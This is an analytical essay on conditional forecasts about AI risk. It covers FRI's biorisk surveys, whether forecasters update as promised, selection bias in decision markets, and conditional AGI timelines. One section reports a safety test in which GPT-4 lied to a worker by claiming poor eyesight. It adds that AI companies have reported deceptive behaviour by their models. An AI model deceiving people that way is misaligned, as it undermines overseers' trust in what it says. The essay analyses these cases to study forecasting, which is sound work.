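The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3 percent chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute then asked for the same forecast under thirteen scenarios about what large language models might be able to do. In the scenario where AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert's forecast was 1.5 percent, five times the baseline. The generalists' answers were similar.

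The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a short summary of the study, says the experts were asked to suppose that AI achieved this result in the first quarter of 2026. Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030, so they had to imagine much faster progress than they expected. The two medians fit that view, because a forecaster who goes from 0.3 to 1.5 percent on learning that something has happened can't coherently have given it more than a 20 percent chance.

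FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, then found that OpenAI's o3 model could already match a group of top virologists. The result dates from April 2025, almost a year before the date in the condition and at least five years before most participants expected it. o3 scored 43.8 percent on the test, according to the post *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, while individual experts averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties, even with internet access. FRI thinks AI has probably also reached a second of the thirteen capabilities, giving strong answers to long-form questions about biological threats.

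If the experts updated as they said they would, their median forecast should have risen to about 1.5 percent. FRI has reported no second survey of these 68 people, so the study can't show whether it did.

### A similar question to other forecasters

FRI later put a very similar question to another group. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The survey accompanied a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI can do in biology. Active Site first contacted FRI about the trial in August 2025, so the survey came at least four months after o3's result.

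These forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3 percent, the same as the baseline in the earlier study, even though the indicator that was supposed to multiply the risk by five had occurred. A footnote implies that the median was 0.2 percent for all 77 people and 0.3 percent for the 65 who later answered again.

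The comparison is suggestive at best, because the second group had a larger share of superforecasters and some of its members may not have heard about o3's result. The definition of the outbreak was also slightly wider, but that should have raised the forecasts if it had any effect.

### Before and after a trial

The same survey comes closer to directly testing whether people update as they said they would, because FRI went back to the same people. In the trial, Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to do eight weeks of laboratory tasks with either internet access alone or internet access and LLMs. Before anyone knew the results, the median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet-only group and 27 percent of the LLM group to complete all three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The virologists were furthest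 off, with a median forecast of 40 percent for the LLM group, compared with 16 percent for the superforecasters.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the results. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models and got various results. The median risk was 0.3 percent if 5 percent of the LLM group succeeded, 0.7 percent if 25 percent succeeded against 5 percent in the internet group, and 1.3 percent if half succeeded. By these forecasts, someone who expected about 25 percent to succeed and then saw 5 percent should cut their risk forecast by more than half. The actual median fell by a third, so the group moved in the direction it had indicated,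 but perhaps not as far. However, the forecasts were for a different trial, and because the medians were rounded to a tenth of a percent, the real fall could have been anything from almost nothing to more than half. Parry and colleagues don't compare the change each person indicated with the change that person made, which would show whether people moved as far as they had said they would.

It isn't clear that the trial caused the revisions. Parry and colleagues picked out the 15 people who had predicted the results most accurately, and six of them (40 percent) lowered their forecasts. Of the other 50, who had more reason to be surprised, 20 (also 40 percent) lowered theirs. The forecasters had seen one another's predictions as well as the results, and their forecasts moved much closer together. About a quarter of them had started at 0.005 percent or lower, and someone who started that low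 might well go up after learning that the median was 0.3 percent, however badly the LLM group had done.

The forecasters cut their estimates of what novices could do in a laboratory by much more than their estimates of an outbreak. This is reasonable because an outbreak also depends on what people want to do and who tries to stop them. A coherent update is smaller when the milestone is further from its indicator, which makes it harder to distinguish from noise in a sample of 65.

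### Three indicators with a 2030 deadline

The trees study has no such before-and-after comparison yet, but by December 2026 enough time has passed to check whether some of its indicators came true as worded.

One of the 2030 questions was about deceptive AI. The expert who suggested it had imagined an AI system doing something bad or deceptive after deployment, with an analysis showing that this wasn't a mistake. FRI's short summary likewise describes a costly incident. But the full criteria allow any of three things:

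- a system from one of the top three AI companies does something unintended that prompts an inquiry, which reports that the system acted, or may have acted, deceptively towards its developers or deployers
- such a system causes at least $10,000 of damage, and a panel of experts concludes that it was hiding its plans
- a top AI company publicly reports that one of its state-of-the-art systems engaged in "deceptive" behaviour or something equivalent

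The last of these does not require damage, an inquiry or deployment. Leading companies have described deceptive behaviour by their own models in safety reports, so its criteria appear to have been met. They were arguably met before the forecasts were made. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had lied to a worker during a safety test, claiming to have poor eyesight. Four months later, the superforecasters gave the question a 32 percent chance and the experts gave it 66 percent, so they must have had something more serious in mind.

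The question on deep learning revenue can't resolve "yes" until the figures for 2030 are in. It requires revenue to at least double over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030, according to any one of four named market research firms. By the end of 2026, only two of these periods have ended, 2023 to 2025 and 2024 to 2026. A single period of slower growth would be enough for a "no", even if total growth exceeded the elevenfold increase that the question requires by 2030. This would happen, for example, if revenue grew eightfold by 2026 and then by 80 percent over the next two years, which would put it at more than fourteen times its starting level by 2028.

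The status of the question on autonomous purchasing depends on how its criteria are read. One of the three requires only an executive's statement about how much of a large company's purchasing is done by AI. FRI noted that 1,922 listed companies had sales of at least $1 billion in 2013, so a great many executives could settle the question with a single optimistic statement that nobody would have to verify. Another criterion depends on the number of users of products "designed to autonomously make complex, novel purchasing decisions". A shopping assistant that picks a product and waits for the customer to approve it does not meet that wording. An assistant that booked a whole trip within a budget without asking again probably would. Before the interviews, AI appears to have already passed the expert's original, much lower threshold of $1 million a year, at least if the software that retailers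 use to reorder stock counts as AI.

The table gives the average forecast of extinction if the indicator occurs, as implied by each group's answers. Each figure is the group's average forecast multiplied by its average relative risk, as in FRI's diagram of the experts' views.

| Indicator | Position in December 2026 | Superforecasters, starting from 0.25% | Experts, starting from 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
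| A leading company's AI system behaves deceptively | Appears to meet the criteria | 0.8% | 19% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years | Does not yet meet the criteria | 0.6% | 20% |
| AI does purchasing autonomously | Depends on the reading | 0.25% | 27% |

If FRI ruled today that the deception question had resolved "yes", the superforecasters would have to roughly triple their forecasts to be consistent with their own answers. Few would probably feel bound to do so if the ruling rested on a company's account of a test. The purchasing question would not change the superforecasters' forecasts whatever the ruling, but it would raise the experts' average by ten points.

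FRI plans to survey participants again starting in 2030, which would make such mismatches hard to interpret. If AI met the deception criteria in 2023 or 2024, participants answering in 2030 will have seen at least six years of other news. The samples are also tiny. Only five experts answered the deception question, and some may drop out, as 12 of Parry and colleagues' 77 forecasters did in three months. Asking people again within weeks of each indicator's resolution would be better. FRI posted the revenue question on Metaculus and Manifold, where it will be resolved publicly, but did not post the deception and purchasing questions there.

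### Forecasts that moved with no indicator

The leading indicators in the adversarial collaboration also have until 2030, and before then they can only resolve "yes". A forecaster should still adjust her forecast as time passes without a "yes". Yael, the concerned participant in the last section, gave a 31.5 percent chance that evaluators would find AI able to replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Suppose she thought the finding was equally likely to come in any month, and it had not come by December 2026. The chance of it coming by the deadline would then be about 18 percent, and her forecast of catastrophe should have fallen from 22.9 to 21.4 percent. If a follow-up survey found that her forecast had moved by ten points, the missing finding could explain very little of the change.

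FRI has questioned some of the collaboration's sceptics again in the trees study. All eight superforecasters in that study had also taken part in the collaboration. They gave their forecasts of extinction in July 2023, and seven of them answered the survey on combined scenarios between February and May 2024. Five hadn't changed their forecasts, one had raised theirs from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, and another from 1 to 4.2 percent.

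Both revisions raised the odds about fourfold, more than the group's average update for any of the 2030 indicators except administrative disempowerment. The second forecaster had nearly reached the range of the concerned experts, all but one of whom started at 5 percent or more. Neither forecaster could coherently have given such a rise more than about a 25 percent chance beforehand, yet two of the seven made one within ten months. This suggests that their earlier forecasts were less settled than they looked, though it doesn't show that anyone was incoherent, because all seven had lived through the same events.

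These forecasts also bear on one of the collaboration's indicators, whether the median superforecaster would put AI extinction at 5 percent or more by 2030. The median of these seven was still below 1 percent in spring 2024, and the highest was below 5 percent. Seven people with a known history of scepticism can't represent superforecasters in general, but nothing in their answers suggests that the indicator was close to coming true.

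No deadline in the tree had arrived when the two forecasters changed their minds. They might have come to think the indicators more likely, which would raise the overall risk even if every conditional forecast stayed the same. But in the simplified tree, the risk is 6.21 percent if both the pathogen and mass-death indicators occur and about 0.47 percent if neither does. To quadruple the overall risk only by shifting probability from the second case to the first, the forecasters would have to raise the chance of both occurring from under 3 percent to about 50 percent. They would not make that change in less than a year without also rethinking the rest of the tree.

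McCaslin and colleagues offer two explanations: events in the months between the surveys, or the exercise of thinking through the scenarios. A conditional tree handles neither well. It has branches only for the events its authors thought of, so a forecaster who reacts to some other event has to change the numbers at the ends of many branches. It also has no branch for a forecaster rethinking his own estimates. If he adds up sixteen scenarios, finds that they imply 0.4 percent, and decides that this is more sensible than the 0.1 percent he gave before, he has corrected an error without learning anything new about the world. An indicator's value of information can't include such corrections, because the formula assumes that his present probabilities already reflect everything he believes.

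A forecaster of AI timelines may likewise build a careful tree of task lengths and coding speed-ups, then shift her date by three years because of an essay or an afternoon spent using a new model. The tree would still be a useful record of what she had thought, but anyone watching only its indicators would not know that her forecast had changed.

### Three explanations for a mismatch

The forecaster in the earlier example said she would put the probability of automated coding by 2030 at 70 percent if AI could do six-month software tasks by the end of 2027. If METR reports in late 2027 that AI can do these tasks, she might instead say 55 percent.

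AI may have met an indicator's wording without doing what the forecaster had in mind. For example, it might manage six-month tasks only when the work is easy to check, whereas she had pictured ordinary engineering. She should then be able to say what is missing, and ideally would have said so beforehand. The deception question has this problem because either a serious incident or a paragraph in a safety report could meet its criteria. A forecaster who gives such a question a single conditional probability has to average over very different events, and the mildest will usually happen first.

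Other evidence may also have arrived in the meantime. Suppose a chip shortage had cut her forecast from 46 to 31 percent before METR's report. Her original pair of forecasts implied that the indicator would multiply the odds of automated coding by about 2.7. If the shortage didn't change the indicator's strength as evidence, the same multiplier would raise 31 percent to 55 percent. At 55 percent, she would be responding to the indicator as she said she would, even though she is 15 points below her original conditional forecast. A follow-up survey therefore needs her forecast from just before the indicator resolved, and should compare the change in odds with the change her original forecasts implied.

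When an indicator comes true, a forecaster may also depart from her conditional forecast because she made it carelessly. Someone who said 70 percent when asked to imagine six-month tasks might have said 55 the next week. The one-minute and 20-minute surveys in the trees study give some idea of how common this is. For the 2030 indicators, the superforecasters' conditional forecasts of extinction in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.2. Their probabilities for the indicators themselves had a correlation of 0.37, and the average probability rose from 24 to 30.5 percent. The conditional forecasts for the later indicators were much steadier, with a correlation of 0.92. Part of the instability must come from the haste of the first round and from changes to the wording of some questions. Still, forecasters whose answers change this much before anything has happened can't be expected to match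 them years later.

The epidemic forecasts are the best available case for comparing these explanations, if we treat the two groups of forecasters as interchangeable. Experts in the first study said that o3's result would multiply the risk by about five, from 0.3 to 1.5 percent, but the second group still put it at 0.3 percent. Other evidence could explain the whole difference only if it had lowered the risk to about 0.06 percent before the result. Better safeguards are the obvious candidate. The experts in the first study considered a scenario where AI had made many non-experts dangerous. They thought that protections against misuse of AI models, together with compulsory screening by companies that sell synthetic genetic material, would cut the risk in that scenario from 1.25 to 0.4 percent. The same reduction, by a factor of about three, would bring 1.5 percent down to almost 0.5, so even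 forecasters who assumed both measures would be in place should have ended up above 0.3.

The second group might have thought that a written test is weak evidence about laboratory work. The trial's results later supported this view, but the group didn't know them when they first answered. The median forecaster then expected LLMs to more than double the share of novices who succeeded. People who believed that AI was already this helpful, and still put the risk at 0.3 percent, had not simply dismissed the technology.

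That makes careless answers to the conditional questions the most likely explanation, though differences between the groups could account for much of the gap. An expert who works through thirteen alarming scenarios may feel that each one deserves a higher number, and may never ask whether she would be five times as worried if it happened. FRI could easily check this by asking the same conditional question twice, some weeks apart, while the indicator is still undecided. If the two answers differ by as much as the eventual mismatch, the mismatch would not be evidence that experts failed to update.

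## Conditional markets and selection on the condition

People who bet on their answers to a conditional question can lose money by answering carelessly, while survey respondents lose nothing. In the 1930s the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would take either side of a bet on it. Her conditional probability is then the price of a *called-off bet*, which returns everyone's money if the condition fails, as conditional bets on Manifold do.

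De Finetti's argument shows why the price has to be the conditional probability. The forecaster from the first section gives AI a 40 percent chance of completing six-month software tasks by the end of 2027, and a 28 percent chance of doing so and then automating coding by 2030. Suppose she will trade ordinary bets at those odds, but sells the called-off bet on automated coding for 0.60. A stranger buys it, then sells her a bet that pays 1 if both events happen, for 0.28, and another that pays 0.60 if AI does not complete the tasks in time, for 0.36. He has taken in 0.64 and spent 0.60. Whatever happens, the called-off bet pays him exactly what he owes her on the other two, so he keeps 0.04. This profit disappears only at a price of 0.28 / 0.40, or 0.70.

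Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using such prices to advise on decisions. His slides *Conditional Markets* show that the market doesn't need refunds. In his example, a trader splits a dollar into one note worth $1 if American troops move and another worth $1 if they stay, then splits each note again according to whether there is a war. The rate at which people swap "war and troops move" notes for "troops move" notes gives P(war | move). If the troops stay, both notes are worthless, so the swap has cost nobody anything. A general could compare this price with P(war | stay). Hanson calls this a *decision market*, and he calls government by such markets *futarchy*, in which voters choose the goals and markets choose the policies.

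The comparison can mislead the general, because the worlds where troops move may differ from the worlds where they don't in much more than the troops' position.

### Fast and slow worlds

Suppose AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal probability, and nobody yet knows which. The indicator occurs in 80 percent of fast worlds and 20 percent of slow ones. The milestone occurs in 70 percent of fast worlds and 10 percent of slow ones. The indicator has no effect of its own on the milestone. Out of 100 worlds:

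| Progress | Indicator | Worlds | Worlds that reach the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Occurs | 40 | 28 |
| Fast | Does not occur | 10 | 7 |
| Slow | Occurs | 10 | 1 |
| Slow | Does not occur | 40 | 4 |

The indicator occurs in 50 worlds, and 29 of them reach the milestone, so P(U | c) is 0.58. Of the 50 worlds without it, 11 reach the milestone, so P(U | not c) is 0.22. Called-off bets should sell at those two prices. But if somebody forced the indicator to occur in all 100 worlds, say by paying engineers to meet its wording, 40 would reach the milestone, as many as before. Statisticians write this probability, 0.40, as P(U | do(c)), where do(c) means that someone made c happen rather than just observed it.

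The whole 36-point gap between 58 and 22 percent comes from selection on the condition. Eighty percent of the worlds with the indicator are fast, and 80 percent of those without it are slow. The indicator would still remove 0.100 bits of uncertainty, or 10.3 percent of the maximum, nearly as much as the task-length indicator in the first section.

### Two coins

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, applied this point to futarchy. In its example, the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is one in three given that Hillary Clinton wins the presidency and one in four given that Jeb Bush does. The causal effects of the two victories give no reason to prefer either candidate, but a market would favour Bush.

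The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight has pressed the objection hardest. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) examines a play-money market that put the chance of anyone launching a nuclear weapon in combat that year at 18 percent if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine. Other markets put a launch at 6 percent overall and the declaration at 5 percent, which together imply a 5.4 percent chance of a launch without a declaration. The obvious explanation is that NATO and Russian planes would clash and the war would escalate, and Dynomight thinks it is probably correct. But the prices also fit a second explanation, that a declaration would reveal NATO's leaders to be more aggressive than people had thought, and aggressive leaders might start a nuclear war in some other way.

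Choosing dates carefully removes part of the problem. If the condition concerns next month and the outcome is two years away, the outcome can't have caused the condition. But a third factor, like the leaders' temperament or the speed of AI progress, can still influence both.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 post by Dynomight, argues that the problem remains even if the market itself makes the decision, so that no general or politician can act on hidden motives. The post uses bent coins as an example. A contract pays $1 if a coin lands heads. A trader thinks the coin's chance of heads is either 20 or 60 percent, with equal probability, so she would normally pay up to 40 cents. The seller then promises to scan the coin first and refund her unless the chance of heads is at least 50 percent. She gets her money back if the chance is 20 percent, so she can pay up to 60 cents without expecting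 a loss. Other traders can have the same effect as the scan. If they know more than she does, the bet will tend to go ahead when the coin has the higher chance of heads.

Selection on the condition can even put the options in the wrong order. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B has a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The market flips whichever coin has the higher price at the close and refunds bets on the other. A trader who expects the truth about coin B to come out before the close should bid more for B, because she will probably win if it always lands heads and get a refund if it always lands tails.

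Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, ran this market. Under its rules, coin B's nature would be revealed 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a post from the site's newsletter, traders bid coin B up to 90 percent, although everybody knew that its chance of heads was 59 percent. Another user tried to correct the price by creating derivative markets on both coins, but failed.

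### Hanson's reply

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson agrees that the prices are biased and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He had been calling the problem "decision selection bias" in talks since 1999. He thinks it arises only when new information arrives after traders set a price and before someone decides.

He works out the price in Bailey's market by assuming that traders sometimes leave the wrong coin on top even after the reveal, at some rate α. Coin B's price before the reveal should then be

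0.59 × (1 − α) / [0.59 × (1 − α) + 0.41 × α]

An error rate of 5 percent gives a price of 96 cents, and an error rate of 14 percent gives 90 cents, the price Manifold's traders reached. At 50 percent, the choice of coin is unrelated to its quality, and the price falls to the correct value of 59 cents.

In Bailey's market, traders would know the truth about coin B by the close, so the price would be right. Dynomight therefore designed a version in which the bias could last until the decision. Each day, a random number gives the market a 1 in 30 chance of closing at once and a 1 in 30 chance of revealing coin B. The reveal comes before the close only half the time, and coin B's price until one of them happens should be about 74 cents. If the market closes first, coin B is flipped. Choosing B over A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but B would still be chosen if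 coin A landed heads 73 percent of the time, and that choice would lower the chance by 14 points.

To address this, Hanson proposes holding a new market just before each possible moment of decision, with three options (coin A, coin B or wait). He would also allow trading by people with inside knowledge of the decision, and would announce its timing shortly beforehand. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, includes a worst case constructed so that prices favour keeping a chief executive even though the traders' own information supports dismissal. Hanson varies the assumptions and finds that such reversals are rare.

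*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes that, using the example of a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square. The statue would make the country slightly poorer. But if traders believe that a market would approve such a thing only when the economy was strong, bets on national welfare conditional on approval become worth more. The market then approves the bull, so the belief is self-fulfilling. The argument works only if approval gives traders information they couldn't already infer from the prices. It is therefore weakest in the last minutes of a busy market, when Hanson would read the prices, and strongest where traders know little and expect others to know more.

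There is little evidence from real decisions. The essay on futarchy cites a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of prediction markets that Ford ran among its employees in the mid-2000s. The markets asked whether customers would like a car feature if Ford tested it, and traders overpriced the unpopular features. They may have reasoned that Ford would test a silly idea only if it had some hidden merit, which would be selection on the condition. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have cancelled those markets without counting the bets as losses, so traders might have lost nothing by overpricing them. Manifold's newsletter points out that real policies don't come with exactly known odds and a scheduled reveal, and describes a second experiment in which traders used conditional markets to choose moves at rock paper scissors. They won 4–3, but someone choosing moves at random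 would win such a match about half the time.

### What a causal answer costs

The surest way to make a conditional price measure an effect is to choose the condition at random, which corresponds to an α of 50 percent in the coin market formula. But people set up decision markets to help them decide, and a random choice would not use the market's forecasts.

Dynomight therefore suggests randomizing only sometimes. The decision-maker rolls a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 20, she decides by coin toss and the bets count. Otherwise, everyone gets their money back and she can use the prices as she likes. In the fast-and-slow example, a bet that counts only on a 20 would sell for 0.40 whether or not the toss had produced the indicator.

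Voiding the other bets matters. If the decision-maker tosses a coin 5 percent of the time but lets all the bets stand, the two prices move only from 0.58 and 0.22 to about 0.57 and 0.23, which shrinks the spurious gap by a twentieth. Hanson proposes a milder step, randomly rejecting 5 percent of the changes that the market would have accepted, because abandoning a good idea usually does less harm than adopting a bad one. A reader of his post asked whether the market wouldn't have to be conditional on the decision being random. That seems right. If the market accepts half of all proposals, random rejections make up only about 5 percent of all rejections, so the price conditional on rejection still mostly reflects proposals that traders disliked.

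Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price when most bets are voided, as with the unlikely conditions on Manifold. Under Dynomight's rule, a bet on one of two actions has only a one in forty chance of counting. One remedy is to raise the stakes. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes markets on whether scientific results will replicate, in which researchers repeat only some of the studies. If a study had a one in ten chance of being repeated, winning bets on it pay ten times as much. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) shows that this kind of scaling gives a forecaster the same expected payoff as if every market paid out.

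The sponsor must still give every available action some chance of being taken, and Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011) found in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* that reducing that chance increases the sponsor's worst-case loss. If a disastrous option has a one in a thousand chance, the sponsor may have to carry it out and then pay the bets on it at a thousand times their normal size. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) starts from the same problem, that good incentives sometimes require the decision-maker to choose actions she expects to be worse.

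Rarely counting the bets also lowers the expected cost of manipulation. In an example from the essay on futarchy, bets count 1 percent of the time, and otherwise officials give a contract to the bidder with the higher market price four times out of five. A bad contractor could risk about 160 times the contract's value on pushing up its own market price and expect to profit, because it would lose the money only once in 200 times. Scaling up the stakes would weaken this strategy by multiplying the contractor's losses too.

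One easier substitute that Dynomight considers is to run separate markets for each value of a suspected third factor. This would help if the question writer could list all such factors, but that is usually impossible. Another, suggested by Hanson, is to count bets on an election only if the vote is very close, so that the result is almost random. A similar market on an AI law could count bets only if the law passed or failed by a vote or two. Dynomight warns that a close result may itself change what happens next.

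Dynomight also doesn't think that changing the payout rule could avoid these drawbacks. Two traders might agree on how likely the market is to go ahead and on what would happen if it did, but disagree about what a cancelled coin would have done. Any rule that refunds cancelled bets gives them the same expected return, so they will bid the same amount despite having different overall estimates for the coin. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* presents this as a theorem. Hanson doesn't contest it in his reply, but would remove the reason for cancelled and uncancelled coins to differ.

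### Watching an indicator without touching it

*Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal* distinguishes between asking what happens in worlds where an event occurs and asking what happens if someone makes it occur. A person watching for signs of automated coding, such as AI completing six-month software tasks by the end of 2027, is asking the first question, because she won't bring the indicator about herself. Nobody can decide at random whether that indicator occurs, but her question doesn't require it. In the fast-or-slow example, if she learns only that the indicator has occurred, she should put the milestone at 58 percent, even though the indicator did nothing to cause the milestone. A randomized market would give her 40 percent, which answers the second question instead of hers.

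So most of the criticism of decision markets doesn't apply to conditional forecasts of AI timelines, unless the indicator is something people choose.

Government policy is the clearest case. Suppose a government has a 60 percent chance of restricting large training runs if progress is fast and a 10 percent chance if it is slow. The restrictions would cut the chance of the milestone from 70 to 50 percent if progress is fast and from 10 to 5 percent if it is slow.

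| | With restrictions | Without restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone, for someone who sees what the government does | 44% | 28% |
| Chance of the milestone, if someone imposes the choice regardless of progress | 27.5% | 40% |

An observer is right to raise her forecast when she hears of the restrictions, because they are a sign of fast progress. An official who read the same two conditional forecasts as advice would wrongly conclude that restrictions speed AI up, when they actually slow it down. FRI's participants faced this ambiguity in their questions about regulation. When a conditional pair has a policy as its parent, question writers therefore need to specify whether forecasters should predict the outcome given news of the policy or estimate the policy's effect. Forecasters have to estimate the effect from their understanding of the policy, because bets on the observed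 outcome won't settle it.

The other case is an indicator that developers pursue for its own sake. If companies learn that investors watch a particular benchmark, they may train systems to do well on it. Suppose this raises the indicator's chance from 80 to 90 percent in fast worlds and from 20 to 60 percent in slow ones, without changing the chance of the milestone in either. The correct forecast given a "yes" drops from 58 to 46 percent. The forecast given a "no" stays at 22 percent, because a "no" is still four times as likely in slow worlds as in fast ones. A forecaster can allow for this if she expects it when she answers. Otherwise she will answer 58 percent for a "yes", which is correct only if developers don't target the indicator.

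### The day the indicator comes true

An observer may still be wrong to adopt the posted conditional forecast on the day the indicator occurs, because she learns something more specific than the condition. If the condition was "AI completes six-month tasks by the end of 2027", she also learns which system did it, in which month, and on which tasks.

Her 70 percent for automated coding is an average over different ways of meeting that condition. She might break it down like this:

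| How AI reaches six-month tasks | Chance | Automated coding by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2027, on most kinds of software work | 0.06 | 95% |
| By mid-2027, only on tasks that are easy to check | 0.04 | 70% |
| Later in 2027, on most kinds of software work | 0.10 | 79% |
| Later in 2027, only on tasks that are easy to check | 0.20 | 58% |

The probabilities add up to 0.40, and the weighted average of the last column is 70 percent, so the table is consistent with her original pair. But the last row, the most likely way for the indicator to come true, has half of the probability and should move her forecast to 58 percent, 12 points below her posted answer. The second least likely way should move it to 95 percent. If AI hasn't met the condition by mid-2027, her starting forecast should also have fallen by then, from 46 to about 42 percent.

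Knowing when and how broadly AI met the condition, as well as whether it did, would raise the expected value of information from 0.114 to 0.144 bits. A question writer could get part of this gain by setting two deadlines or two standards of breadth, though this would require more questions.

Other news will usually arrive on the same day. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) gives an example from politics. After a new scandal, traders raised the chance that Graham Platner would drop out of the Democratic primary in Maine from 9 to 96 percent, and the chance that the Democrats would win the election from 54 to 63 percent. Dividing the 9-point rise by 0.87, the increase in the probability that he would drop out, suggests that the party's chance of winning would be about 10 points higher without him. As the post notes, this assumes that the news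 affected the party's chances only by making Platner likely to leave.

If the scandal also lowered the Democrats' chance of winning by three points whoever ran, the true difference would be nearly 14 points. A called-off market on the day before would then have priced a Democratic win without Platner at about 67 percent. Once he was almost certain to leave, the correct probability was 64 percent. The traders would not have been wrong, because most of the ways he might have left didn't involve this scandal.

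A larger complication could arise if the report that AI had completed six-month tasks came with news that the government was restricting further training in response. Suppose the forecaster expected such restrictions in a quarter of the worlds where AI met the condition, and would put the probability of automated coding at 46 percent with them and 78 percent without. The average is again 70 percent. When the report comes out, she should move to 78 percent if there are no restrictions and stay at 46 percent, where she started, if there are. Staying at 46 percent would be consistent with her earlier forecasts, even though the indicator had come true.

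The posted answer can also fail because of what she learned earlier. The correction from the last section, multiplying her current odds by the factor that her original pair implied, works only if the earlier news and the indicator bear on the milestone in separate ways. In the fast-and-slow example they don't, because the indicator is informative only about which kind of world this is:

| Chance that progress is fast, just before the indicator occurs | Milestone before | Milestone after | Factor by which the odds rise |
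|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 40% | 2.4 |
| 50% (when she posted her forecast) | 40% | 58% | 2.1 |
| 90% | 64% | 68% | 1.2 |

If a year of disappointing results has cut her belief in fast progress to 20 percent, the indicator should raise her forecast for the milestone to 40 percent, well short of the posted 58. If a year of impressive results has raised that belief to 90 percent, her forecast is already above 58 before the indicator occurs, and the indicator adds only four points. Multiplying the odds by the original factor of 2.1 would give 79 percent in that case, which is higher than the milestone's chance if progress were certain to be fast. A forecaster can redo the calculation when the indicator occurs if she recorded her assumptions about fast and slow worlds beside her conditional pair, because 58 and 22 alone don't contain enough information.

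## Timeline dates that hold only if a condition is met

People tend to repeat a forecast's date and leave out its condition, even when the forecaster stated the condition carefully. Several well-known dates for advanced AI are conditional forecasts, and most of them come without a matching forecast for the case where the condition isn't met.

### A median year of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects monthly forecasts from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. A heading in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median forecast for AGI as 2050. In the underlying survey, from April and May 2026, the institute first asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert answered 80 percent.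 It then asked when this would happen, supposing that it does, and the experts' median answer was 2050.

To count as AGI, a system has to be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. (A footnote in the same post describes the bar as top human performance, which is higher.)

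Multiplying the experts' dates by 80 percent gives a rough overall forecast:

| Panelists agree that AGI exists | If they agree before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent between 2050 and 2065, or in about 2057 if it rises steadily. The superforecasters also gave 80 percent for the first question, and their conditional median was 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 was about 40 percent.

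These products are only approximate, because medians of separate answers may not be consistent with each other. The figures Metaculus displays for a conditional pair can have the same problem. FRI could avoid it by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

The conditional median can also move in a misleading direction. Suppose an expert whose answers match the table becomes more doubtful that AGI will arrive before 2100, and moves 10 percentage points from the years after 2065 to "not before 2100". Her forecast for every year up to 2065 stays the same, but her chance of AGI before 2100 falls to 70 percent. Her conditional median is now the year by which her overall chance reaches 35 percent, which is about 2047. Her added doubt has made her quoted date three years earlier.

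The condition also depends on what panelists will agree on, and some of them might refuse to agree for years after a system met the definition. *Introducing LEAP* describes a project lasting three years, so for most of the century there may be no panel, and respondents have to imagine one.

Even with the condition restored, the experts' dates may be too late. In the same survey, experts forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, according to METR. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That is one benchmark over a few weeks, but the experts had expected such progress to take most of the year.

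On average, the experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of agriculture or greater. The table shows only about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, so they seem to think AI could have such an impact without meeting LEAP's definition of AGI.

### As fast as technically feasible

The AI Futures Project's dates now assume that companies and governments will let AI develop as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it down. Lifland and colleagues explain this in an appendix to their August update. The supporting documents for their earlier forecasts implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, but in practice the forecasters hadn't thought much about them, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none.

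This makes their earlier dates hard to interpret. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, but they didn't say whether the median allowed for a slowdown. A forecaster who stops allowing for one will give an earlier date even if her view of the technology hasn't changed. That could explain some of the slight shortening the group reported in August.

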